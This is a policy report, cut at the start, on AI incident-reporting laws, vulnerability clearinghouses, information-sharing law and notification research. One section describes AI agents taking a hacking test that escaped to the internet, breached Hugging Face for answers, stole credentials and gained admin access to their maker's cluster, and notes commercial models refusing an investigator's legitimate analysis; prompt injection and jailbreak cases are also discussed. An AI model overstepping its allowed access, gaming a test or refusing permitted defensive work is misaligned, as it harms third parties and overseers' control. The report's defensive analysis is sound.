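| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death, serious harm, major disruption of critical infrastructure or a breach of fundamental rights involving a high-risk AI system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most widespread or disruptive cases | The national market surveillance authority | No general publication | Due in August 2026, but the EU agreed to postpone the high-risk rules it depends on, mostly to December 2027 |
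| EU Cyber Resilience Act | A vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, or a severe security incident, in a product with digital elements | Warning in 24 hours, details in 72 hours, final report later | The national incident response team and the EU agency ENISA | Makers must inform affected users; authorities can inform the public | Reporting duty in force since 11 September 2026 |

These laws cover different kinds of incidents. SB 53 and the RAISE Act concern very large harms from the most capable models, so a prompt injection that leaks a price list falls far below their thresholds. Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers systems in sensitive uses such as hiring or medical devices, whether or not an attacker was involved. A separate part of the Act requires makers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

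The Cyber Resilience Act comes closest to ordinary security reporting. It covers AI products that are software or devices supplied in the EU by their maker, including the cloud services those products need to work. It may not cover a chatbot that people use only through a website. The Act never mentions prompt injection, but it could well apply to an indirect injection that criminals were using against an installed office assistant.

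Supporters of voluntary reporting can argue that it is faster and more detailed. A security engineer can share a suspicion with a trusted colleague at another company before anyone knows what happened, and can include a working prompt that a lawyer would delete from an official filing. Supporters also share the Frontier Model Forum's worry that people will write fewer such messages if a regulator might treat them as admissions.

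Mandatory reporting is better suited to failures that a company would prefer not to disclose. Under a voluntary scheme, the company with the most embarrassing failure has the strongest reason to stay silent, and nobody can tell whether a lack of reports means that nothing went wrong. A regulator that receives every serious case can compare companies and notice patterns that no company would see alone. The weak point of mandatory reporting is the definition of what must be reported. The narrow definitions in California and New York spare the state many trivial reports but miss most attacks on AI systems in everyday use.

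The deadlines also show what each law is for. A report after 15 days can help an official learn from an event, but it may come too late to stop an intruder who needs only hours. The Cyber Resilience Act's staged reporting seems the best of the four for security, because a maker can send a short warning within a day and explain the cause after finding it. AI companies could also share the technical details voluntarily.

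### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI models were taking an internal test of hacking skill when, without being told to, they reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers. The dates below come mainly from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report OpenAI published with it.

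| 2026 | Who noticed, and who told whom |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage; by 8 July it has told the software company JFrog about a flaw in the program involved |
| Week of 13 July | Hugging Face's monitoring, which uses AI to sort alerts, flags the intrusion |
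| 16 July | Hugging Face tells the public, without knowing whose AI was responsible; it also reports the attack to law enforcement |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI leads to one of its test runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about stolen credentials, and the two companies realise they may be investigating the same event |
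| 21 July | OpenAI admits publicly that its models were responsible |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a detailed technical timeline |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its full report; the research organisations METR and Redwood Research publish an independent one |

The earliest warning did not reach the people inside OpenAI who needed it. According to the company, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant. They had the software rebuilt and let the tests resume. Better reporting forms for outsiders would not have helped, because both the people who made the observation and those who needed to hear about it worked at OpenAI.

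The delay between 16 and 20 July is more relevant to sharing between companies. Hugging Face's first notice described the attack in general terms and listed no threat indicators that OpenAI could have searched its logs for. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored elsewhere. It contacted Hugging Face and learned that the company had already replaced two of the credentials because of the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

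Hugging Face then reported that the address of an OpenAI server also appeared in its investigation. If Hugging Face already had that address on 17 July, when OpenAI first called, and the two companies had compared findings that day, OpenAI might have stopped the tests sooner, possibly before the agents gained administrator access to one of its own computer clusters on 19 July. But Hugging Face may not have found the address by 17 July, or may not have known whose it was.

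OpenAI released details more slowly than Hugging Face. On 24 July, Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding more information and that neither company had given the exact date of the attack. Combs (2026) noted similar calls for transparency, and the FBI declined to comment. Forlini (2026) contrasted the 23 pages of Hugging Face's second publication with OpenAI's seven bullet points. OpenAI's August report filled many of the gaps, and the outside review gave readers an account that OpenAI had not written.

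Hugging Face later corrected how long it had said the attack lasted and how it had described the datasets, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. On 30 July it also corrected what it had written about a third party's role. Publishing early still seems justified, because it told users within days that they should replace their access tokens. But anyone who copies an early account into a catalogue has to go back and check it against later corrections. OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, states that no customer data was stolen, but OpenAI's August report describes agents downloading a private file from a Hugging Face user's account.

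Other organisations could use several parts of what the companies published. JFrog's customers could install a new version of its program, and Willison counted eight CVE numbers credited to OpenAI in the release notes. The security company Elastic used the public account to write rules for detecting similar attacks. When Hugging Face investigated its attack with AI, it first tried commercial models, but they refused to analyse the attacker's commands because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an intruder. It then used an open model on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials inside the company. It advises others to choose and test such a model before they need one.

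The owners of other affected services learned about the incident piecemeal. On 28 July OpenAI (2026) reported that its models had used exposed credentials for four accounts on four other services during the incident, and said it would notify the owners directly. By late September it had notified dozens of third parties, including in cases from a wider review of its models' training and testing, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). It also published anonymised summaries. Other developers can use these to learn what to look for in their own tests, but users of an unnamed service can't use them to find out whether the agents reached it. Other AI companies disclosed worrying events of their own (ABC News, *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, 2026).

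The incident is also hard to classify. Hugging Face reported it as an intrusion. OpenAI first treated it mainly as a security matter and later, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, as a case of models pursuing a task by means their makers did not want. CISA's playbook would clearly cover Hugging Face's report, but it might exclude OpenAI's findings about why the models behaved as they did, because those could count as AI safety. A reporting scheme that accepted only one of the two would lose the link between the intrusion and the models' behaviour.

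None of the four laws clearly required a report in July. Only SB 53's reporting duty had taken effect. Because nobody was hurt, that duty would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, and lawyers could argue either side. If the same thing happened now, it would also be unclear whether the Cyber Resilience Act required a report. Its duty to report exploited vulnerabilities depends on a "malicious actor", and an AI agent trying to pass a test may not be one.

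### Open publication or restricted circulation

OpenAI first called Hugging Face because Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the incident, but the two companies found the connection by comparing credentials in private. A public notice reaches people the sender doesn't know are affected. In private, companies can also share credentials, server addresses and suspicions about who is responsible, all of which would have been reckless to publish on 16 July.

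It usually makes sense to give different audiences different parts of a report. Users need to know quickly that something has happened and what to do about it. Threat indicators should go to organisations that can search their logs for them, while a working exploit or jailbreak should go only to those who can fix the flaw or test the fix. Once a patch is out, the finder can publish a full technical account, since defenders then gain more from it than attackers do.

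A flaw in a model may never get a complete patch, so people who favour restriction argue that a working jailbreak should stay private for as long as it works. This is reasonable when the jailbreak could help somebody cause serious physical harm, but deployers still need a general description of it, which can leave out the prompt. Permanent secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking whether the company has done anything, and removes much of the company's incentive to act quickly.

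The value of secrecy depends on who else already knows about the flaw. If two teams have found it independently, as happened with one of the PHP flaws, a restricted report may mainly keep defenders from learning about it. The researcher with the jailbreak could send the full prompt to all four companies on the same day and give them a shared date for publishing a description that leaves the prompt out. If the prompt is already circulating on social media, deployers should get that description immediately.

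## Government clearinghouses and the legal protection of companies that join them

A researcher who finds a flaw that affects a dozen companies would have less work if one central body took the report and passed it to all of them. Since 2025 the US government has planned two bodies that might do something like this. The first, an AI-ISAC, was meant to spread warnings about threats to AI. The second, Gold Eagle, opened in July 2026 and handles flaws that AI finds in all kinds of software. Before a company reports anything to such a body, its lawyers will want to know whether a regulator or a customer could use the report against it.

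### From an AI-ISAC to Gold Eagle

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called on the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC), where critical infrastructure operators would share information about threats to AI security. Unlike most ISACs, it would have served many industries, which makes sense when hospitals, banks and power companies rent the same few models.

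A private body also called the AI-ISAC launched in October 2025. It is not the center in the plan, so a company that gets an invitation from "the AI-ISAC" should check who sent it. There is little sign of the official center. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, doesn't mention it. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, a September survey of federal, state and private schemes by the law firm Wiley Rein, doesn't mention it either, but the survey is about vulnerabilities that AI discovers and might have left out a center with a different purpose.

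The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with CISA, the National Security Agency and the national cyber director. AI companies and infrastructure operators could join voluntarily. The clearinghouse was to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm them, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches.

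Other parts of the order deal with criminals who use AI to break into computers, and with tests of how good new models are at hacking. The opening section mentions protecting American intellectual property from theft, which could include copying AI models. But no part of the order sets up a channel for reporting attacks on AI systems.

The White House announced Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon, DHS and CISA, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. A senior official told reporters that models such as Anthropic's Mythos would help look for flaws. A month earlier, the administration had forced Anthropic to take Mythos offline, citing security worries, and then relaxed the order within weeks, so an AI company might reasonably wonder how voluntary its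 cooperation is.

### The flood of reports

Public bodies that track vulnerabilities, like the companies' own programmes, have trouble keeping up with the flaws that AI finds. In April 2026 the US National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity scores and other details to CVE entries, cut back its work. In September CISA stopped publishing its weekly roundup of new vulnerabilities. *CISA ends weekly vulnerability roundups as part of shift to prioritization approach* (Geller, 2026) links the decision to CISA wanting to help companies sort through the reports that AI produces. CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, had called for "ruthless prioritization" at a security conference the month before.

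CISA also published a plan to improve the quality of CVE records as their number surged. Starks (2026), in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*, reports that outside experts were sceptical. One complaint was that CISA had not released figures on the records' current quality, without which nobody can tell whether it improves.

Like the growth of an attack catalogue, a rise in CVE entries doesn't prove that attacks have increased. But every user of the affected software has to find out whether each flaw matters to them, and they have less time to do so than they used to. According to Cybersecurity Dive, hackers can use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes. In March the security company Mandiant put the average lag between an exploit and the patch for it at seven days.

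### How a report moves through Gold Eagle

Officials use the name Gold Eagle for both a group of agencies and software. In July the White House described it as an organisation in which government and industry work together. In a fact sheet on 14 August, CISA called it a "software capability" for processing reports that people produce with AI.

Both versions depend on a website called VINCE, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment. Since 2020, researchers and software makers have used it to discuss flaws before publication. Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center hosted it, and CISA helped pay for it. A successor called VINCE-NT went live on 17 September 2026. CISA hosts and manages the new system itself (French, 2026, *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure*). The new form has clearer fields, and publishing an advisory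 is now partly automated.

Suppose a bank's security team uses an AI model to scan an open-source library that thousands of companies depend on, and the model reports 40 possible flaws.

The first step is **intake**, and public accounts differ on whether VINCE or Gold Eagle receives the 40 reports first. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute told Cybersecurity Dive that VINCE would take them in, then use automation and AI to analyse and rank them. *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026), summarising CISA's fact sheet, says that Gold Eagle screens the reports and that those meeting the requirements for coordinated disclosure open a case in VINCE. In both accounts, software sorts the reports before a coordinator takes up a case. CISA tells people with a traditional vulnerability report to keep using VINCE. The original site also accepted anonymous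 reports, though CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* warns that anonymity limits how far a reporter can take part in discussing a case.

The next step is **validation**, which establishes whether a flaw is real. Perhaps 25 of the bank's 40 are real. Experts disagree about how much of this work people still have to do. Dan Lorenc, who runs the security company Chainguard, considers the worry about false reports "a bit outdated" because organisations have become much better at using models such as Mythos. Katie Moussouris, who co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, points out in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle* that even Anthropic relies on people to confirm what its models find.

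The third step is the **removal of duplicates**. If four other banks have scanned the same library with the same model, its maintainers could receive five differently worded versions of each report. Ideally, Gold Eagle merges these and sends one. The executive order also calls for participants to coordinate their scanning so that they don't all search the same code. That can work only among participants. Moussouris notes that other researchers will keep scanning whatever they like and writing to the maintainers directly, so she thinks the realistic gain is that government agencies stop duplicating one another's scans.

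**Ranking** decides which of the remaining flaws need attention first. The government can contribute intelligence that a volunteer maintainer lacks about which industries and products foreign hackers are targeting. But the right order also depends on the organisation. A flaw in software for viewing X-rays may be urgent for a hospital and irrelevant to a bank. CISA's directive on ranking gives federal agencies four criteria, and by Moussouris's reading at least two of them produce different results in different organisations. A central ranking is probably most useful to a small water company or town council that has nobody to make its own.

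The last step is **delivery**. The library's maintainers get the report, then write and release a patch, and users get an advisory to install it. At the July launch, a senior official said that the administrators were still building a system to distribute vulnerability information without leaks, and that an unspecified number of engineers from government and industry would help fix flaws. Nobody has to act on what Gold Eagle sends them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) describes Gold Eagle as a way of coordinating repairs without directing companies to make them.

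No published figures show how well any of these steps works. The White House announced in July that Gold Eagle had already begun to take in and rank vulnerabilities, but gave no figures for reports, confirmed flaws or patches. Jamison's summary of the August fact sheet contains none either. A month after the launch, Cybersecurity Dive reported that it was still unclear how much value the programme would create.

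### How far it covers attacks on AI systems

The executive order refers to "software vulnerabilities", so Gold Eagle is for the most part not the place to report a prompt injection. The "AI" in "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" refers to the use of AI to find those vulnerabilities, but a deployer could easily think it means attacks on AI.

AI products contain ordinary software, so there is some overlap. The flaw in the development tool Langflow would fit well. EchoLeak, the prompt injection flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, probably would too, because Microsoft could fix it in its own product.

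The clearinghouse is poorly suited to a jailbreak that works on four companies' models, because the jailbreak may fail on the next attempt and may never have a complete patch. Duplicates are also hard to recognise, since two jailbreaks with no words in common may exploit the same weakness. The clearinghouse could still pass the report to all four companies, which would help a good deal, but neither the order nor CISA's descriptions include a commitment to do this.

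Attacks in progress, such as the supplier's theft of prices or the mass copying of a model, go through the ordinary incident channels. These are the cases where an AI-ISAC might have been useful.

### The dispute over a central body

At the launch of Gold Eagle, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said it would coordinate work on AI-discovered flaws and their patches at a speed and scale "never seen before". If AI lets attackers find the same flaws, defenders need to avoid having several teams confirm one bug while other bugs go unexamined. Bob Costello, formerly CISA's chief information officer, adds in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that sharing would most help local governments and other small operators, which can't find and assess new flaws on their own.

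Some of the programme's critics see some value in it. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that a clearinghouse which confirms findings, merges duplicates and sends fixes to everyone affected would have "real value if it is executed well". Lorenc thinks the government has an important role in telling people about a vulnerability and what they can do about it. He sees Gold Eagle as "a place you go when you know something needs national coordination", and doesn't expect anyone to report there first.

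Moussouris's main objection concerns fixing flaws, which is already the bottleneck in the companies' own programmes. She compares a disclosure programme that has no process for repairs to an animal without a digestive system. Suppose 1,000 reports arrive each week, 600 of them are wrong or duplicates, and the people who write patches can fix 100 flaws. A perfect filter would save them from handling the 600, but 400 genuine flaws would remain, so the backlog would grow by 300 a week. After ten weeks, a new report at the back of the queue would wait 30 weeks. Better ranking could ensure that the 100 repairs each week are the most important ones, but only more people or tools that write reliable patches would shorten the queue.

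The executive order does little about that. It directs officials to look for grant money for AI that detects vulnerabilities, not for the maintainers who fix them. Moussouris suggests that governments should pay those maintainers, consider making commercial vendors legally liable for faulty software, and require companies that profit from open-source libraries to contribute to their upkeep. These measures would cost far more than a clearinghouse and take far more political effort, but they address the step where most reports get stuck.

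The coordinators may also run short of staff. Moussouris warned in August that the CERT Coordination Center didn't have the money for enough analysts, and Cybersecurity Dive reported that submissions could wait weeks or months as a result. CISA has since taken over the platform and is now responsible for staffing it, but the takeover doesn't make hiring easier. Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee the agency's tracking of software flaws, was about to leave after nearly six years (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years*).

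Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI coding security company Corridor, objects to the new body itself. He told Cybersecurity Dive that "there's no need for the government to step in here" because private projects are doing the job well. He still wants the administration to restaff CISA, the agency Congress tasked with warning people about vulnerabilities, and to rebuild its relationships with industry. Cybersecurity Dive reports that Trump cut CISA back, ended an important arrangement for working with companies and froze many partnerships with infrastructure operators. CISA has also been absent from the public work of the White House's AI task force and its three subcommittees.

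Critics also doubt that the Treasury is the right department to lead. One reason to choose it is that large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. But researchers and software makers have worked with the CERT Coordination Center for decades and know people at CISA, while the Treasury, in Moussouris's words, "has neither the coordination mission nor those relationships". This objection seems stronger than the claim that private projects are enough. The industry coalitions that coordinate fixes have no access to government intelligence, and some of the people who praise them have a commercial interest. Lorenc's company leads one of the coalitions, and Stamos's sells security for AI-written code.

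A central database of unpatched flaws is also an attractive target, because an attacker who breaks into it gets information that would otherwise require breaking into more than a thousand projects. CISA now hosts the database, and Moussouris mentions that the agency left keys to its Amazon cloud accounts in a public code repository for six months, which is a reason for concern about the database's security. The designers could reduce the risk by deleting the technical details of a flaw once the software's maker has them, or by storing only enough to recognise a duplicate.

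IT-ISAC, the technology industry's information-sharing centre, favours working through the ISACs that already exist. Noah Ringler, who used to lead AI policy at DHS, likewise sees no clear need for a separate clearinghouse when the government could put more resources into existing structures. An ISAC's members already know one another and have agreed on confidentiality rules, so it could start circulating reports of prompt injections quickly. It is less suited to coordinating repairs to an open-source library, whose maintainers are unlikely to belong to any ISAC.

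Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, has argued for an AI threat fusion center, where analysts from several agencies would combine what each agency knows. They might notice that a group copying one company's model also sent the malicious emails that another company's assistant read. Gold Eagle can't do this, because it collects reports of flaws in code and receives little information about who is attacking whom. A fusion center would depend even more on companies' willingness to share, since it would need their customer logs and suspicions as well as their bug reports.

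### What the 2015 law protects

Companies' willingness to share information about attacks depends in part on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 ("the 2015 Act"). People often call it "CISA 2015", but it is older than the agency called CISA and separate from it.

The Act protects private organisations that share two kinds of information for a cybersecurity purpose. "Cyber threat indicators" include technical signs of an attack, vulnerabilities, and methods of exploiting them. "Defensive measures", such as a filter rule or a patch, detect, prevent or limit a threat.

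If a company follows the Act's rules, courts have to dismiss a lawsuit over the sharing itself. Competitors can exchange indicators without breaking antitrust law. The company keeps its trade secrets and legal privileges, and the public can't obtain the information through a freedom-of-information request. Government bodies also can't base enforcement action against a company on an indicator it shared, although they can use indicators when they draft new rules. In return, the company has to remove personal information it knows isn't directly connected with the threat.

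The protection is limited to the act of sharing and doesn't cover the flaw itself. If a bank reports an unfixed flaw and thieves then use it to steal customers' data, the customers can still sue over the theft. A regulator can also still find the flaw in its own inspection. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that submitting vulnerabilities to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits. Banks may be particularly nervous because the Treasury, which leads Gold Eagle, also contains the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which regulates national banks.

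The other limit is that, for most electronic reports to the government, the sender is protected from lawsuits only if it uses a process that DHS runs. CISA is part of DHS, so its takeover of VINCE may help, but hosting the website doesn't settle whether VINCE counts as the process the Act means. The executive order can't fill such gaps, since it states that it creates no rights anyone can enforce against the government. Wiley Rein advises companies that are unsure to ask a lawyer whether a contract with Gold Eagle could protect them instead.

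Shane Barney, the security chief at Keeper Security, told GovCIO Media & Research that companies had seen little detail about their protections. He would like Congress to amend the law to shield companies from legal consequences when they report their own problems in good faith. That would bring in more reports, but if the protection were too broad, a careless company could escape responsibility for a breach by reporting the flaw just before it was sued.

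### Whether it covers prompt injections and model flaws

Congress wrote the Act seven years before ChatGPT, and the Act's definitions don't mention AI models. They define a vulnerability as a feature of hardware, software or a procedure that could help somebody defeat a "security control". A security control protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its information. The table applies a plain reading of these definitions to some typical reports, but a court might read them differently.

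| Report | Does it suit Gold Eagle? | Is it a threat indicator under the 2015 Act? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI model finds a bug in a mail server that lets outsiders read messages | Yes | Yes, a vulnerability |
| A hidden line in an email can make an office assistant leak files | Probably, as a flaw in a product | Probably, since it defeats a control on confidential information |
| The hidden line and server address from an actual theft of prices | No, this is an incident | Probably, as a method of attack and a technical sign of it |
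| A jailbreak makes a chatbot explain how to build a weapon | Probably not | Doubtful, since no system or stored information is at risk |
| Thousands of accounts copy a model's abilities by questioning it | No | Uncertain |
| A model deletes a database by mistake | Only if a software flaw caused it | Probably not, without an unauthorised effort to do harm |

Jailbreaks are difficult to fit under the Act. A company could argue that the model's refusals are a security control, which the jailbreak defeats. But the Act is about protecting computers and data, while refusals protect the public from what the user might do with the answer. The argument is much stronger if the jailbreak also makes the model reveal its hidden instructions or misuse a tool, so whoever reports the jailbreak should record any such effect.

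Whether the Act covers copying a model is uncertain for a different reason. The Act excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer terms-of-service agreement, and someone who pays for an account and asks the model a great many questions may have done only that. Using false identities, stolen payment cards or a trick to decrypt the model's hidden reasoning would make the copying look more like an attack on a system.

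These doubts also affect sharing between companies. If a jailbreak isn't a threat indicator, rival AI companies that share it can't rely on the Act's exemption from antitrust law. That may be one reason the Frontier Model Forum's director asked Congress for clearer guidance. An amendment that named attacks on AI models would remove most of the uncertainty, and would probably be easier to write than a general definition of AI security.

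### A law that keeps expiring

Congress passed the 2015 Act with a ten-year limit, and it first expired at the end of September 2025. Congress has since renewed it through short extensions attached to spending bills, with gaps between them. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) counts two lapses, while Matishak's *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (2026) refers to "a handful". The latest extension moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026, according to DiMolfetta's *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (2026).

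On 8 December, three days before that date, the House introduced another spending bill. It would fund the government until 19 March 2027 and extend the Act again, but it still had to pass both chambers.

Hardly anybody argues that the Act should end. The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a multi-year renewal. Banks, utilities and other industries want the protections to last until 2035 and have asked Congress to add them to the annual defense bill (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Experts consulted by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, also want a long renewal. The main obstacle has been Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee. He insists that a long-term renewal include a provision about speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing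 law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Democrats are due to take over the committee in 2027, which may make a longer renewal easier.

When the Act lapses, its protection continues for information that companies have already shared but doesn't cover anything they share afterwards. Sharing remains legal in most cases, but a company's lawyers have to judge each exchange under ordinary privacy, contract and antitrust law, and many will advise waiting. Waiting does the most damage to warnings that lose their value within days, such as a list of addresses from which an attacker is sending malicious documents. At the July launch, a senior official told reporters that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" if the Act were not renewed.

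The government's ANCHOR-CI council gives officials and operators of critical infrastructure a place to confer, but it doesn't give them liability protection. A company that wants to keep sharing information during a lapse in the Act needs to prepare beforehand, by signing confidentiality agreements with the organisations it would warn first and having its lawyers approve in advance what its engineers may send. Even without the Act, it can normally tell a software maker about a flaw in that maker's product.

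## What ordinary cybersecurity shows about whether sharing prevents attacks

Clearinghouses, reporting laws and liability protection are all based on the assumptions that organisations act on the warnings they receive and that attackers then succeed less often. Information about attacks on AI has not been shared for long enough to test either assumption. In ordinary cybersecurity, organisations have shared information for decades, and researchers have run experiments in which they warned some organisations immediately and others later.

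### Experiments with warnings

*Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025) distinguishes disclosure of a new flaw from notification of organisations whose systems still have a known flaw. The experiments concern notification. A campaign has thousands of recipients, so researchers can randomly divide them into groups.

The best-known case is Heartbleed, a bug in the encryption library OpenSSL that let outsiders read passwords and keys from a server's memory. It became public on 7 April 2014. Later that month, researchers scanned the internet and found 588,686 machines that were still vulnerable. They left out embedded devices, which made up 56% of the total, because the owners probably couldn't patch them. They emailed a random half of about 4,600 network operator contact addresses on 28 April and the rest on 7 May. Each email listed the operator's vulnerable machines and linked to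 a recovery guide.

Within a day, 20.6% of the operators in the first group had patched at least one machine, compared with 10.8% of those still waiting for an email. After eight days the figures were 39.5% and 26.8%. Because operators were assigned to the groups at random, the emails almost certainly caused this gap of about 13 percentage points. The second group caught up after its own emails went out, and both groups levelled off at around 57%. The experiment therefore shows that warnings speed up patching, but it doesn't show how many operators would never have patched without one.

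All seventeen operators who answered a follow-up survey had already known about Heartbleed. Some didn't control the affected servers, and others had missed machines in their own scans. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the email was useful because it listed affected machines, rather than because it announced the bug. A public catalogue or guideline can describe a bug, but it doesn't list each operator's affected machines.

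Several of the same researchers then tested what a warning should contain and who should receive it. *You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) covered three problems: industrial control systems that anyone could reach over the internet, firewalls with openings their owners had probably overlooked, and servers that attackers could use to flood others with traffic. The researchers sent some operators a short message, some the same message with a link, and some a detailed explanation with steps to take. In other cases they wrote to national response teams, or asked US-CERT, the American one, to pass the information on. The table shows the share of operators that had fixed at least one machine two days later.

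| Who received the warning | Firewall openings | Exposed control systems |
|---|---|---|
| The operator, with a detailed message | 9.8% | 6.8% |
| The operator's national response team | 3.1% | 1.7% |
| US-CERT, for passing on | 1.4% | 1.0% |

After two weeks, operators who had received the detailed message were 2.4 times as likely as unwarned ones to have fixed a firewall, and three times as likely to have fixed a control system, but no more than 18% of any group had fixed anything. The firewall comparison is weaker because the researchers had to warn everyone before they published, so they compared the warned operators with behaviour in the preceding weeks.

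Detailed messages did about 56% better than short ones after two days, but the gap later narrowed and was not statistically significant. More detail is probably worth including, since it takes little effort and reduced follow-up questions. Sending a second message a month later to operators who had ignored the first made no difference.

Operators whose details went to US-CERT did no better than those who got no warning, which should worry anyone who runs a clearinghouse. One national response team told the researchers it had received nothing from US-CERT. *Make notifications great again*, a study of campaigns to fix misconfigured nameservers, also found that writing directly to operators worked better than going through their customers. Letting recipients test their own system on a website worked no better than a plain message.

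Many warnings never reach anyone. In another experiment, researchers sent 35,832 reports about vulnerable web applications, and only 2,064 (5.8%) reached somebody. When the owner read a report, a fix followed about 40% of the time, which implies that a little over 2% of all the reports sent were read and followed by a fix. After a month, 74.5% of the applications were still exploitable.

Recipients also need a reason to act. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, warnings about servers that attackers could use to flood others had no significant effect. The servers' owners had received similar warnings before, and the floods harm other people. *Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) studied a stronger measure, in which an internet provider cut off customers with such a problem until they dealt with it. Of the customers cut off, 87% fixed the problem, compared with 76% of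 those who only got an email. More than half of those who were not notified also stopped being vulnerable, often because the vulnerable device had only been online briefly. The 11-point gap is therefore a better measure of the cut-off's effect than the 87%.

### The list of exploited flaws

Nobody has run a comparable experiment on the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities list, which CISA started in November 2021, so the evidence comes from comparing flaws on the list with flaws that aren't. According to CISA's *BOD 22-01*, the directive that created the list, attackers have used fewer than 4% of all known vulnerabilities. A short list of those can save a security team a lot of work. But attackers used 42% of these flaws on the day they became public and 75% within 28 days, so many warnings come after the first attacks.

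*A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) used scans of more than a million organisations by Bitsight, a company that sells security ratings. Half of the flaws listed in the catalogue were gone after 174 days, compared with 621 days for other flaws. Severity may explain part of this gap, because nearly 60% of the listed flaws in the sample had the top severity rating, against 30% of the others. Among flaws with that rating, organisations fixed listed ones 2.6 times as fast as others, but there was almost no difference among flaws of medium severity.

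Listed flaws differ from unlisted ones in more than severity. Attackers are using every flaw on the list, so pressure from the maker, press coverage and fear of ransomware would speed up repairs even if CISA published nothing. Bitsight also measured repair time from when it first detected a flaw at an organisation, not from when CISA listed it. Comparing repair speed just before and just after listing would better show the list's effect.

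CISA reported a much smaller difference when the list passed 1,000 entries. It found that repairs took an average of nine days less for listed flaws, and 36 days less for those on internet-facing machines. CISA has an interest in showing that its list works, and Bitsight has an interest in showing that companies need monitoring, but their figures also measure different things. Bitsight's is a median for organisations around the world, including many that have probably never looked at the list.

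Comparing federal agencies with other organisations is more revealing, because anyone can read the list but only agencies have to meet its deadlines. For the most severe flaws with a one-week deadline, agencies met it 53.6% of the time and other organisations 34.2%, according to Edwards. Agencies may also differ in budget or staff, but the obligation probably explains a good part of the gap.

The latest figures are worse. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of listed flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to CyberScoop's report on Verizon's 2026 study of more than 13,000 organisations. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43. Tenable (2026), which supplied some of the data, sells vulnerability scanning and so has a commercial reason to stress the problem. Still, the median organisation had 16 listed flaws to patch, up from 11, and listing more flaws doesn't give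 staff more time to patch them.

### Whether publishing a flaw speeds the fix or helps attackers

The economist Ashish Arora and co-authors studied both effects. In a 2010 paper based on records from the CERT Coordination Center and the website SecurityFocus, they found that disclosure raised a software maker's chance of releasing a patch at any given moment by nearly two and a half times. This supports setting a publication date in advance.

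In a 2006 paper, Arora and two colleagues used records of attacks and found that, on average, flaws that were public and had a patch attracted more attacks than flaws that were secret, or public without a patch. When a maker patched a previously unknown flaw, attacks jumped and then declined. A likely reason is that attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the maker repaired. Both papers are observational and use data from around 2000, when attackers needed much longer to turn a patch into an attack than they do now.

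Heartbleed followed a similar course. Researchers examined stored traffic from four networks and found no attempt to exploit the bug before it became public. The first attempt came about 21 and a half hours afterwards. They counted 5,948 attempts on three of the networks by the end of April, but two-thirds came from services that let people check whether a server was vulnerable, so counting every attempt as an attack would have greatly overstated the danger.

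More attempts don't necessarily mean more break-ins. If attempts double after publication but the share of vulnerable machines falls by three-quarters, the number of break-ins halves, assuming attackers pick targets at random. The outcome depends on whether defenders or attackers move faster, so the speed of patching is central to this research.
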